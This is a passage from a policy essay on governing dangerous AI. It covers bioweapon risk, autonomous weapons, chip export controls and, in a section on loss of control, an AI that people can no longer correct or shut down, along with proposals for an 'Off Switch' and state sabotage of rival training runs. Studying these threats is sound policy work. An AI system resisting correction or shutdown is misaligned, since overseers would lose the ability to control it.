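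*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is more pessimistic about relying on defence. It argues that biological weapons look much easier to use than to defend against. This is a strong objection to treating biology like hacking, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to be given to each person.

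Denial therefore deserves more weight here than it does against hacking, even if it somewhat hinders legitimate researchers. Developers could give vetted laboratories access to a hosted model with fewer restrictions, and delay publishing the weights of any model that substantially helps an amateur. The delay would be most valuable if governments used it to screen DNA orders better and stockpile protective equipment.

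### Autonomous weapons and military rivalry

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, has sought a ban since the early 2010s, partly by following the example of the landmine campaign. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared its strategy with the successful campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They concluded that the strategy was unlikely to work because it followed those campaigns too closely.

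Campaigners can show the public a landmine, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes by updating the software. Two drones may differ only in whether a person approves the attack, which a photograph of the wreckage will not show. This makes it hard to define exactly what a treaty should ban, to check that armies comply, or to blame a particular supplier.

The landmine campaign's main argument, that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, may not last against autonomous weapons either. Improved sensors and software might make them better than a frightened soldier at telling the two apart. Rosert and Sauer would therefore rely more on human dignity, arguing that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They also favour requiring human control over the use of force, which would avoid having to define a banned class of weapon.

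Governments have rarely banned a weapon before seeing what it does in war. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a review of past treaties by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, identifies the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a major exception. That ban concerned a narrow product that was designed to cause a particular injury and that armies had not come to depend on. Project Ploughshares thinks governments can still identify harmful uses of AI in advance and should forbid weapons that use AI to select and attack people.

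Armies would accept a rule about use more easily than a ban on the technology, though the rule would be harder to verify. It might also lead to a stronger agreement, since weaker ones preceded all six treaties that Project Ploughshares reviewed. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons and three opposed it. But Russia was one of the three, and the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that countries expecting to fight Russia would be reluctant to give up a useful weapon.

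Stigma may still persuade consumer technology companies to stay out of weapons work, as Google did for a few years. It has much less influence over a specialist firm whose main customer is the defence ministry, and an army can also develop the software itself.

Denying compute would do little against small autonomous weapons, which run on cheap processors. Gupta and Reddie explain that if a drone costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy equipment worth millions, the side with more expensive equipment may be unable to afford its losses. A small model that helps more drones hit their targets could therefore matter more than a much larger model with no military use.

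One proposal would define a weaponised AI system by what somebody intends to do with it or what it can already do, regardless of how much compute it needed. Independent evaluators would keep testing combinations of software, data and hardware on dangerous tasks. If a test showed that a group of mid-range chips could find software flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

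Defining the harm more precisely would give export controls a clear purpose and make them harder for companies to bargain away. It could also show that no practical threshold exists. If a cheap processor can guide a weapon, officials would have to restrict a component that manufacturers also put in cameras and factory robots. A more precise definition does not create a chokepoint, so it may only help officials see sooner that they need a different policy, such as better defences against drones or rules on how armies use them.

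Chip controls are more useful in the wider military rivalry, because using large numbers of AI agents to analyse intelligence or design weapons takes a lot of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has. But they warn that a country which fears falling permanently behind may attack before it is too late. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme for a similar reason. Denial can therefore preserve a military lead while making the rival more willing to take risks.

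### Loss of control over highly capable AI

People would lose control of an AI system if they could no longer correct it or shut it down. Even a responsible developer could cause this by accident, and one failure could be too many. Stigmatising developers would be difficult because campaigners have no victims to point to, governments badly want the technology, and most leading developers would have to give up the work that justifies their value. The main condition in favour of denying capabilities is a physical chokepoint, since training the most capable models still takes very large numbers of chips from a few factories.

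Controls aimed at one country are poorly suited to the risk of a developer losing control of its own model, because keeping chips from China does not stop this from happening at an American company. Supporters of the controls can reply that a larger lead gives American developers time to be careful. That helps only if they use the time for safety, and they are racing one another as well as China.

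Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Barnett and Scher expect that governments will eventually need to use it, and that a halt might last decades while researchers learn to make such AI systems safe. They compare four futures and rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt, medium if countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and high under either light regulation or an American government project to dominate AI.

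These ratings are judgements, and someone who thought AI systems would be easier to control would give different ones. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and would still leave a medium risk that the world gets stuck with a bad political order.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how governments might enforce a limit on the compute used to train AI models. Chips could be designed to stop after a set number of operations, or to work only with a valid licence. An international register would record where chips went and who bought them, and governments would limit how many chips factories could make. Experts would lower the compute limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance using less compute.

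Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In 2025 *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated built-in location tracking as having no working prototype, though Nvidia's tracking software is a step in that direction. The paper found no technological obstacle to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or shutting down chip factories in a way that other countries could verify. It therefore suggests a worldwide pause in making new AI chips as a simpler emergency measure. Rival governments could check this themselves, because the factories are few, large and fragile. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so a pause would be less effective the longer governments wait.

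Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that voluntary pauses can overcome military competition. They expect countries to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disrupt the training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strike its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want countries to spell out in advance how they would respond, let rivals see into their data centres, and build the data centres far from cities.

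This is capability denial by force, and it could go badly wrong. Barnett and Scher point out that developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments watch progress and interfere. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level. A government might also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

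Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, with people keeping control by much the same means they use for other technologies, and they think drastic restrictions would themselves do harm. A halt would sacrifice enormous benefits to prevent something unlikely if they are right, but resilience would be of little use if they are wrong and people lose control. The dispute over a halt is mostly about how dangerous the systems will be, which the history of landmines or chip smuggling cannot settle.

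An Off Switch is attractive partly because people on both sides of that dispute could support it. Governments could introduce chip registers and inspections without committing to a halt, and these would also help against smuggling. The strongest objection is that a government able to stop all AI development could abuse that power, for example by stopping every project except its own. An international body with inspectors from rival countries would reduce this danger but take longer to set up.

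Stigma alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to abandon its main product. It may work better against particular conduct, such as releasing a model despite a worrying test result, if outsiders can find out about it. It could also persuade voters that governments should step in, which is probably its most important use against this risk.

### How the strategies affect each other

Public disgust has often made it politically possible to deny capabilities. The White House withheld cluster munitions from Saudi Arabia after investigators publicised the harm in Yemen, and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made it harder to oppose chip controls. Three chip measures were already in the defence bill when the scandal broke. Campaigners who want stricter AI rules therefore need detailed proposals ready before an incident, because public attention may fade before they can write them.

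Stigma can also make companies more willing to enforce the rules. Governments rely on companies to check their customers, and a company that fears bad press about smuggling has a reason to check more carefully than the law requires. Nvidia agreed to make smaller foreign cloud companies install tracking software only after its dealings with Megaspeed had become a national embarrassment. But a company may lose interest when reporters do, so it makes sense for governments to make such promises legally binding while the company still wants to look cooperative.

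Denial can strengthen stigma, as the blacklisting of spyware vendors did, but only if the government acts consistently. When the United States allowed sales of H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, it became harder to argue that such sales were dangerous. Removing people from a sanctions list without explanation has a similar effect.

Denial aimed at one country creates a bigger problem when it looks like an attempt to protect another country's companies. Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so a norm on what is safe to publish would need their support. The Chinese government sees American chip controls as a threat to global supply chains, so it is unlikely to see a US government request about open-weight models as purely about safety.

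Countries with few chips have their own reasons to be suspicious of the proposed norm. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer the kind of chips AI needs. For most other countries, an open-weight model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending their data abroad. If rich countries ask them to give up open-weight models and offer nothing in return, the norm will look like a way to keep them as customers. The Nonproliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power partly to address the same complaint.

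The nuclear record also suggests that rivals can cooperate. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s while Western countries were still restricting what they sold to the Soviet bloc. Neither side wanted more countries to have the bomb. China and the United States could similarly agree to withhold help with biological weapons while continuing to compete over chips.

Governments would make such an agreement easier by separating controls meant to preserve a military lead from rules against misuse. Controls of the first kind will always treat countries differently. Rules against misuse should apply to every developer, including domestic ones, and should depend on what a model can do and who is trying to use it. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models mixed the two purposes by using nationality to prevent misuse, and it cut off allies whose support a shared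 rule would need.
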